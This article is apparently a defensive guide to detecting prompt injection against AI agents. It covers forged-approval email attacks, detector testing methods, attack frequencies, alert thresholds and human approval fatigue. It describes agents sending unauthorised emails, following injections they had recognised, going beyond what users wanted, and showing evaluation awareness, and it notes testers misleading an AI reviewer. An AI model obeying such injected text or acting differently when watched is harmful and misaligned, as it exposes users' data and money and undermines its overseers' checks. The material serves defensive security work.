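But an attacker can fake the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker write emails with false claims about what the user had approved, and revise them after each failure. The attacker got an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.7% for the original emails. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases.

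This is a good reason not to let the model work out where a message came from by reading it. Ordinary software can authenticate the sender, record which part of a page each sentence came from, and look up an approval in the company's system. Even with these checks, an honest colleague can be wrong, as the case of Tom and the forged notice shows.

#### Define the agent's purpose in advance

An operator can write down an agent's purpose, as in an Intent Profile, before the agent reads anything hostile. A stranger then cannot widen the agent's role with a persuasive request.

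Mavali and colleagues object that nobody can list the permitted actions for a long, exploratory task in advance, because the necessary steps become clear only as the agent works. AgentDyn's results support this objection. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, completed none of the tasks, and Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent needed later.

Those defences fix a plan or a set of tools, but a purpose can be much looser. The rule "Never pay anyone who is not on the approved list" still lets the agent discover that it needs a one-time code. The experiment with two requests in one email suggests that such limits can work, but nobody has yet tested Intent Profiles on AgentDyn. A purpose also leaves some cases undecided, such as which of two approved suppliers should receive a payment.

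#### Letting content inform an action without authorising it

The three approaches can work together if the detector checks separately what suggested an action and what authorised it. OpenAI's guidance and AIRGuard, a defence quoted in *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), draw the same distinction. In the lamp example, the user's request to buy from this shop authorises logging in to it, and the notice only identifies this as the next step. A review with a link to another site suggests an action that nothing has authorised. The instruction "do what the email says" gives authorisation that is too vague to use until the user or operator adds limits.

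### Separating instructions from data

Many researchers have hoped to solve the problem inside the model, by making it treat some text purely as information. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave this idea a precise definition. Let s be the task, d the data, and x an extra instruction. Let g(instructions, data) be the distribution of the model's possible replies. Then:

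separation = average of D[ g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ]

D measures how different the two distributions are. If the model behaves the same way wherever x appears, its separation score is zero. A model that carries out x when it appears as an instruction, but only processes it when it appears as data, gets a high score.

One practical test of whether a model separates instructions from data uses questions with an unmistakable answer. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text, and the added question is what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the question. The score is the share of questions the model answers when they are in its instructions but not when they are in the data, out of all those it answers as instructions. If a model answers 80 questions as instructions and still answers 60 of them as data, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

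The nine models scored between 13% and 73% with a simple prompt. A better prompt raised GPT-4 from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped write the test. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered when asked fell from 68% to 50%. These models are now old, so the trade-off may be different today. Zverev and colleagues also say that experiments can never prove that separation is impossible.

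Separation would not solve the whole problem in any case. Under the definition, a model should never carry out instructions in the data, but an agent in AgentDyn has to carry out some of them. Separation also does not help when an attack contains no instruction. *SecInfer* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to classify a film review as positive or negative. An attacker who wants the answer "negative" can add criticism to the review. The model correctly treats the criticism as data but still gives the answer the attacker wants.

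### Is there a limit in principle?

Two theorems from 2026 set limits, but both depend on conditions that a system's designers can change.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. They ask how well anyone could tell from the model's internal representation which kind of text it came from. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

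error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot guarantee that rewording or re-encoding untrusted text will never change what it authorises.

The overlap is certain for single words, because a word such as "please" starts with the same representation wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, some overlap in the later representations, which also reflect the surrounding text. Their result rules out a guarantee that attacks will fail, but does not show that they must succeed often. It does not cover systems that process the two kinds of text separately or leave authorisation to software outside the model.

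Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies to any kind of agent or detector. Suppose it receives exactly the same information in two situations, and the action is right in one and serves an attacker in the other. It must then act with the same probability, p, in both:

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate action = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that acts 80% of the time carries out 80% of these attacks and blocks 20% of the legitimate actions. A better model would face the same trade-off, because its input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the attacks from the legitimate actions.

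As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state, the theorem does not show that every deployment contains such a pair. Further evidence can remove the ambiguity. For example, the two refund emails in the earlier table form such a pair for an agent that has only the message, but not for one that can check the company's record of approvals.

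## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published score measures its performance on the attacks and harmless text chosen for the test behind it. An organisation has to run its own test to find out how the detector will perform on its own content. The seven steps below are in chronological order, and the examples assume that Priya's firm is testing a detector for the agent that handles her email.

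### Step 1: Decide what counts as a positive

The firm has to decide whether the detector should flag every email that contains an injected instruction (presence) or only those with an instruction the agent follows (success). This choice determines the label on every test case.

A model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow it while doing another task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, gave 15 models two separate tasks with the same web pages. In one, the model classified each page as containing an injection or not. In the other, it carried out a user's task on the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the detection task. A model's score as a detector is therefore poor evidence of how safely it will act as an agent.

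Tests also need a precise definition of a successful attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands, and scored every run in two ways. A language model judged from the record of the run whether the injection had influenced the agent, and ordinary code checked for concrete traces such as altered credentials. The average attack success rate was 19.6% by the language model's scoring and 15.4% by the code's. For GPT-5.4, the code's rate was higher, at 19.6% compared with 12.6%.

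The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. People labelled 219 of the runs without seeing its answers. They thought the agent had complied in 60 of them, and GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of those (40%). A majority vote among judges from three companies missed about 5%. The sample deliberately included many runs on which the judges disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini probably does better on typical runs. The firm should still have people check some of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

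### Step 2: Collect harmless content from the real deployment

A detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless texts it is tested on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a probe on five collections of harmless text that were not in its training data. The probe flagged 0.4% of a set of general questions but 17.4% of real company emails from Enron. The average over all five was 6.8%, which would mislead a firm that wants to screen email. Fomin also tested a language-model judge with several prompts. With one of them, the judge caught 93% of indirect injections and flagged 19% of harmless texts overall, but it flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

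Public benchmarks often lack realistic harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, every harmless example is a paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini, so the false positive rate measured on it may not hold for real emails with signatures, typos and quoted replies.

To measure how often the detector flags harmless messages, Priya's firm should take several weeks of her actual mail, in the form the detector will receive it, and check that it contains no attacks. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless messages could still have a true false positive rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages without a false alarm.

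The attack cases should be copies of the same messages with an injection added. Otherwise the detector may score well by using some other difference between the two groups. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in the usual way of testing probes on AgentDojo. They trained probes on six open models with the method Dong and colleagues used for their exposure probes, and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a simple classifier with no access to the model or the words reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the length of the text.

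This worked because an injection makes a tool result longer, and the harmless cases came from other points in the attacked runs, before or after the injection. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, even in applications the probes had been trained on.

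### Step 3: Include harmless text that gives instructions

Ordinary email often contains instructions to people, and a detector may have learned to flag anything that sounds like an instruction. The probes in Kale and Vishwanath's study flagged a median of 90% of harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as the attacks.

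Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data reduced these false alarms:

| Harmless case | Flagged by the standard probe | Flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The retrained probes were not trained on the third kind of case, so memorisation alone does not explain this improvement. In applications absent from the training data, however, they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probes caught 95%. The firm has to measure false alarms and missed attacks again after any such change.

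*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for particular shortcuts by changing one feature of harmless text at a time. One experiment removed the words common in attacks from the 113 NotInject texts that contain three such words.

| Detector | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
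| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms but almost none of Deepset's, since Deepset flags nearly everything with or without them. The paper's abstract mentions an increase of up to 50%, but the largest gaps for these detectors come from comparing the texts with a different set of harmless prompts. The table isolates the effect of the words, which ranges from 1 to 30 percentage points.

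A model can also learn to use a text's position in the prompt as a shortcut. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and gave it to models trained to resist injections. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%. Injections often come late in the training examples, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes last. Li and colleagues also argue that such models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but the evidence for this is weaker because they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

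The tests at Priya's firm should therefore include long harmless emails with a genuine request in the final paragraph, and security notices that use words such as "override" and "ignore".

### Step 4: Hold out whole sources of data

Testers usually split each dataset at random into training and test sets. The test examples then share formatting and phrasing with the training examples, so the detector may do much worse on material from other sources than it did in the test.

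Fomin, of the security company Zenity, compared two ways of testing a detector, using 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts. The first randomly divided the texts into training and test sets. The second trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random division and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The AUROC for the other three models tested also fell, by 0.080 to 0.165. On the Enron emails, the error rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

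Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe can give the right answer by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset from the model's internal signals, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Recognising the dataset may not be the whole explanation, because a large gap remained among datasets that contain both kinds of text, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the score. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

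Some families of attacks, like some datasets, need to be held out of training to test a detector. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, trained a small classifier on one family of attacks on web agents. The classifier detected 90% of new attacks from that family and none from any other.

If the firm trains or adjusts the detector, it should reserve some suppliers, software systems and collections of attacks entirely for the test. It also has to fix the threshold beforehand, because choosing the best one for each source would hide a single threshold's failure to work across sources. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies a single frozen threshold across different datasets.

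### Step 5: Test every route by which content enters

Priya's agent may read message bodies, attachments, calendar entries and web pages. A test that uses only message bodies leaves the others unmeasured.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to list the routes by which an injection can reach an agent. Software examines the agent's tools and the file types it can open, and marks those that bring in outside content or can take sensitive actions. It then writes a realistic user request for each source and records which tool brought an injection into the agent's context. After it finds a problem, it temporarily blocks that route so the search moves on to others. The same mailbox can count as two routes if one tool searches it and another summarises it.

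#### The same content in different forms

Detection also depends on the format in which the detector receives the content. Chen and colleagues provided each web page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and as a screenshot, and checked that the injection was present in all four. Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS 20B caught in text, it caught about 18% in only one of the three text formats. It caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when an alert in any format counted.

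Liu and colleagues found larger differences between text-based and image-based detection. No single text detector caught more than 1% of malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% of them from screenshots. Text-based detection worked better for some other attacks.

#### Attacks without explicit instructions

Each route also needs test cases with no explicit instruction. Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious pieces of text from published attacks on web agents, and 2,707 harmless ones. Two people read every malicious piece. A piece counted as containing an explicit instruction only if both agreed that it did, and 601 met this standard. The last column of the table shows the share that at least one of five text detectors caught.

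| Where the text appeared | Explicit instruction? | Prompt Guard 2 | PromptArmor | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page elements | Yes | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Page elements | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image captions | Yes | 13% | 40% | 40% |
| Image captions | No | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Pop-ups | Yes | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

A test with only the first kind of text would have made Prompt Guard 2 look perfect. The detectors are from 2025 or earlier, and PromptArmor ran on GPT-4o, so current detectors may do better. The pop-ups also show that a text detector can miss an attack even when it contains an explicit instruction.

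False alarms add up across a page, as they do across a long email. Together, the five detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. An average page has almost seven of these, so Liu and colleagues estimate that about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm.

#### What INFUSE adds about routes

*INFUSE*, by Nguyen and colleagues, extends testing beyond web pages. It has 40 computing tasks and 56 attacks placed in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Software recorded which of 12 kinds of input the agent was reading at each step. Tests of 19 models produced 26,220 runs with an attack and no defence.

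The paper reports attack success by model, task and type of harm, but not by route, so it does not establish which route is the most dangerous. Success rates differed widely between tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.6% of runs on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Part of this difference may be due to the attacks, since each task received only those that suited its files and outputs.

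The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded there. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent too, because the researchers had selected cases that worked once. Priya's firm should still test the complete agent it will use, rather than rely on results for the same model in other software.

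### Step 6: Let the testers adapt

Fomin reports that published defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, including twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. The firm's testers should therefore know which detector they face, see which attempts it flagged, and have time to revise those attempts. Their report should state how many attempts they had for each case, because a success rate after one attempt can't be compared with a success rate after fifty. If the firm then adjusts the detector, it needs new cases for the next round.

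### Step 7: Report utility together with detection

A detector can make an agent look safe by stopping it from working, as some filters did on AgentDyn. The firm should run Priya's normal tasks with the detector on and off, both with and without attacks, and publish the results alongside the detector's recall and false positive rate.

Some defences make an agent less useful without making it much more secure. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent to their agent's typed commands. With GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 46.5% to 43.0%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 54% to 17%. They tested an adaptation for one kind of agent, so the result doesn't show how well Progent works in general.

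Completing the user's task doesn't prove that an agent is safe. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, although the judge found that 26% of the attacks had succeeded. The model often treated the injected instruction as part of the user's task and carried out both.

Testers also have to report what happened when the detector gave no answer. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 as a detector, it refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages. Of the harmless pages it did classify, it flagged 7% to 9%. Counting every refusal as an alert raised this false-alarm rate to between 20% and 24%, which is the rate a firm would see if its software blocked every page the detector refused to classify.

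### How often current models follow injected instructions

The detector's value also depends on how often the agent would obey an injection without it. Recent tests have measured very different rates. In the table, "goal achieved" means that a program confirmed the attacker's goal was met, and "flagged but followed" means that the model obeyed an injection it had recognised in a separate test. The last two rows show the two *INFUSE* scores. All the attacks were fixed in advance.

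| Test | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++*, 1,024 tasks | Goal achieved | GPT-5.5: 0.5%; Claude Sonnet 5: 2.1%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2.9% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, test pages | Flagged but followed | GPT-5.5: 2.0%; Claude Sonnet 5: 19.7% |
| *INFUSE* | Judge's verdict | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 3.2%; GPT-5.4: 12.6%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 41.9% |
| *INFUSE* | Traces found by code | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 11.4%; GPT-5.4: 19.6%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 36.2% |

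The same paper reports rates of 2.1% and 19.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The 2.1% counts only attacks that achieved the attacker's goal in a simulated environment. The 19.7% comes from a different sample of pages, and GPT-5.4 judged from the response and tool calls whether the model had followed the injection, which can include partial compliance. The 19.7% is incomplete because it leaves out injections that the model followed without recognising them.

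Comparing results between papers is harder still. Chen and colleagues tested agents that read web pages, mostly using injections found on real websites. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their own attacks for agents that could run almost any command. Spending limits also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often ran out of budget before it finished, so its 3.2% is not a sign of resistance. These figures can't show that one model is safer than another unless both were given the same test under the same conditions.

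Test results may also become less representative as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test would follow injections more often in daily use than in testing. Realistic test cases from the firm's own deployment reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

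### Interpreting a vendor's accuracy claim

If one email in 100,000 contains an attack on an agent, a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.999% accuracy for a product that never raises an alert. A high detection rate can be just as uninformative by itself. In Fomin's comparison, Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

Perplexity, which runs a browser agent, has published a claim detailed enough to examine. Its researchers and their university colleagues used *BrowseSafe++* to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. They report that it was 98.3% accurate on HTML pages, cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, and outperformed every general-purpose model they tested, including GPT-6 Astra. A buyer would need to ask four questions about this claim.

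- *What is the denominator?* The 98.3% is the share of 18,350 test pages that the detector classified correctly. Half of them contained an injection, which is far more than in normal browsing.
- *How many of the attacks were aimed at agents?* Here all of them were. An email product's figure may instead consist mostly of spam and of phishing aimed at people, and would then say little about attacks on agents.
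- *How many false alarms were there?* The detector flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML and 7.4% in Markdown, so the buyer has to know which form its own agent reads.
- *Who ran the test, and on what data?* The detector's developers did, and its training and test pages came from the same collection. The rival models had only a prompt and no training on that collection. Under the rule in step 4, the buyer would want results on pages from somewhere else.

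If one in 1,000 HTML pages contained an injection, 100,000 pages would include 100 attacks. At its published rates, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of them and raise about 1,350 false alarms.

Perplexity's own records suggest this concern is realistic. To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that an existing classifier had flagged over roughly a year, and added others that matched suspicious patterns. After removing duplicates, they used three language models to check all the remaining pages. The models confirmed an injection on only 58,036. By that standard, at most about one in nine of the classifier's alerts was correct, although Perplexity may have deliberately made the classifier sensitive.

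## Setting the alert threshold and deciding what an alert does

If attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even when the detector makes few mistakes. An operator choosing a threshold therefore needs an estimate of how often attacks occur in the content the agent reads. The best published figures are for the public web, and there is very little data for email.

### How common attacks are

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its early searches mostly found research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. To narrow the results, Google first used software to find familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally people checked the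 results.

Many of the instructions were pranks, such as a hidden request for the assistant to change its tone. Some were helpful, like a website owner's request that AI summaries include relevant context. Other owners wanted assistants to promote their business or stay away from the site.

Google classed two kinds of instructions as malicious, a small number that aimed to steal data and others that aimed to delete the files on the user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the advanced methods that researchers had published. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts behind this figure, so it shows that cases increased but not how common they are. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers.

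The security company Forcepoint searched the live web for attacks and found some with a clearer financial motive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can make payments. The same templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. Forcepoint looked for attacks rather than sampling pages, so its findings don't show how common such attacks are either.

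Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give one. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems. The rest came from sources such as tutorials and news articles. The real instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million.

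The researchers added 3,312 instructions from targeted searches of two other databases, then sorted the whole collection by purpose. Some instructions count toward more than one category.

| Purpose of the instruction | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
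| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

The right frequency depends on what the operator counts as an attack. Attempts to obtain secrets appeared on only 10 pages in the collection. For injections in general, 8 in a million is a lower bound, because the search could not find injections in unfamiliar wording, in most other languages, in images, or on pages that a site shows only to AI agents. The right frequency also depends on which sites the agent visits. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common in some categories, such as job listings and shopping.

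Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure from the company's own monitoring. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly stable. Check Point considers this consistent with a rise in indirect prompt injection, because long prompts are more likely to contain web pages and documents.

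That is more than a thousand times the rate on web pages, but Check Point counted alerts, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions they had confirmed. A detector that wrongly flagged just under 1% of harmless prompts would produce the same figure even if there were no attacks. Check Point's count may also include hostile prompts that users typed themselves.

The evidence for email is mainly specialists' impressions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, report that the most common injections they see try to make a security scanner classify a malicious message as harmless. One fake cloud storage renewal notice contained hidden text from a genuine Adidas newsletter. They describe attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept, and expect few real ones until such agents are common. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by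 ReversingLabs, has seen no evidence that injection by email is routine or large-scale.

Scans of web pages and email also miss the tools that people download for their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and flagged some as suspicious. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, and 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a kind of task. The percentages for all MCP servers and skills must be lower, since these cover only flagged components.

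### From attack frequency to false alerts

Suppose a large company receives a million emails, of which 100 contain an attack on an agent. This number is an assumption, since nobody quoted above gives a rate for email. The company's detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

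About ten out of eleven alerts are false, although the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless emails. The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate if recall stays at 95%.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The figure in the first row is realistic for research. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest to attack an email assistant, in which the organisers set their detectors' false positive rate below 5%. That rate is reasonable for a contest, where attacks are common, but it could give a company more alerts than it can check. Checking 50,000 false alerts at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours.

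The false positive rate in the last row is hard to achieve and hard to verify. To show that a detector's rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless emails without a false alarm.

Even that rate may not be low enough if attacks are rarer. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues wrongly matched about 10,700 pages out of 1.2 billion, a false positive rate of roughly 0.0009%. But real injections were so rare that only 48% of the pages it matched contained one.

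A company can estimate its own attack frequency by running the detector for a few weeks without letting it block anything. If people confirm 19 attacks among 200,000 emails, and the detector's recall in tests was 95%, the true number is about 19 ÷ 0.95 = 20, or 100 in a million. This estimate leaves out kinds of attack the detector never catches, so people should also check a sample of the emails it did not flag.

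### What a missed attack and a false alarm cost

The detectors in the previous table all had the same recall. With a single detector, the operator can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more attacks. One way to choose is to put a price on both kinds of error:

total cost = missed attacks × cost of a miss + false alerts × cost of a false alert

The next table uses invented figures for one detector at three thresholds, again with 100 attacks in a million emails. Each false alert costs $5, which pays for a few minutes of someone's time.

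| Threshold | Missed attacks | False alerts | Total cost at $100 a miss | At $1,000 a miss | At $20,000 a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10,000 | $50,100 | $51,000 | $70,000 |
| Medium | 5 | 1,000 | $5,500 | $10,000 | $105,000 |
| High | 20 | 10 | $2,050 | $20,050 | $400,050 |

The high threshold is the cheapest when a missed attack costs less than about $330, the medium one when it costs between about $330 and $11,250, and the low one when it costs more. If attacks became ten times as common, both cutoffs would fall to about a tenth of those amounts.

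If a detector's score is a reliable estimate of the probability of an attack, there is a simpler rule. The software should raise an alert when:

probability > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

With costs of $5 and $1,000, the threshold is about 0.5%. Most operators can't use this rule directly, because many detectors, such as PIGuard, give scores that are not reliable probabilities.

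The cost of a miss should be an average over all missed attacks, including those the agent ignores. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing real injections from the web. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials and closed models in 0.6%. If an agent followed 1% of the injections that reached it, and each success cost $100,000, a miss would cost $1,000 on average. An attack written for a specific agent could succeed far more often than these mostly crude injections.

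#### A threshold in a real product

Anthropic has published figures for a similar choice in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions against what the user asked for. A quick first check flags actions that look dangerous, and a slower second check reconsiders only those.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
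|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the 17% is a rough estimate. These cases were not necessarily injections.

Anthropic uses both checks. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second check would prevent about 810 false blocks and let through about 0.1 additional dangerous actions. It would be worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action did more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false block.

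### What an alert can do

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the software does next, so the operator should choose the response before setting the threshold. An agent can also have several thresholds, with a low one for responses that disrupt little, such as logging, and a higher one for those that interrupt work.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What can go wrong after a correct alert |
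|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Time to review the log | The attack goes ahead |
| Warn the agent | The agent may distrust useful content | The agent may obey the injection anyway |
| Remove the passage | The agent loses part of the content | Some of the injection may remain |
| Discard the whole item | The agent loses all of the content | The user may miss genuine information in it |
| Mask the passage and rerun | An extra model run and a delay | Earlier actions may already have done harm |
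| Block the action and let the agent continue | Usually one retry | The agent may try another harmful route |
| Ask a person | An interruption | The person may approve the attack |
| Stop the agent | An unfinished task | Earlier actions may already have done harm |

**Logging** suits a new detector whose false positive rate is still uncertain, and actions that are easy to reverse. It is a poor choice for payments and outgoing email, which are hard to undo.

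**Warnings** don't interrupt anyone. In Claude Code, a separate detector adds a warning to suspicious content before the agent sees it. The model must still resist the injection, and Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model pointed out an injection and followed it anyway.

**Removing a passage** keeps the rest of the content available, which is useful when a stranger has added a comment to an otherwise reliable page. Several filters in AgentDyn made agents much less useful by discarding everything. But if the author of an email tried to attack the agent, the rest of the email is suspect too. An invoice with an injected instruction may also have false bank details, so holding the whole message is safer.

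**Masking and rerunning**, as in IntentGuard's recovery mode, is for alerts that come after the agent has read the content. It causes little disruption if the agent has only been reading, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

Blocking an action doesn't have to end the task. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands control to the user, or stops the agent if no user is available.

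**Stopping the agent** at every alert would end many long sessions for no good reason. If the false positive rate is 0.4% per action and errors are independent, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

### When a person can judge the question

In practice, people approve almost everything, so asking a person is a less safe response than it sounds. Anthropic's earlier article reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

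Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that the people reviewing them are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, but it rejected 90% of the dangerous actions in a test of agents that overstep their instructions.

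Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

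The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The comparison did not measure how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that frequent approval requests are a weak defence.

Frequent requests can also lead people to turn off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found OpenAI staff who had allowed every command that begins with "python", a rule that permits almost anything.

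An AI reviewer can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three, so the user gets three requests instead of 720. However, OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

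The person should be able to answer the remaining questions from their own knowledge or by checking elsewhere. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A user can often settle in seconds whether they agreed. People also push back more on broader questions, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, although some rejections may just reflect a preference for another approach.

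Priya, for example, can say whether she meant her agent to send invoices to a new address, and she can phone the accounts department on a number she already has. She probably can't judge whether a hidden passage in a web page is dangerous, so an alert about one should go to a security analyst.

The request also has to show the facts. "Forward the invoice to accounts?" is easy to approve without checking, whereas "Send this invoice to an address that is not on the accounts list and came from Tom's email?" gives Priya a reason to check. Ordinary software should fill in the recipient, the attachment and the source of the address, because the agent's description could repeat the attacker's claims.

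### Limiting what a missed attack can do

An attack that gets past both the detector and the person is still limited to the agent's permissions. Help Net Security quotes Forcepoint's view that an agent able to send emails, run commands or make payments is a far more serious target than one that can only summarise.

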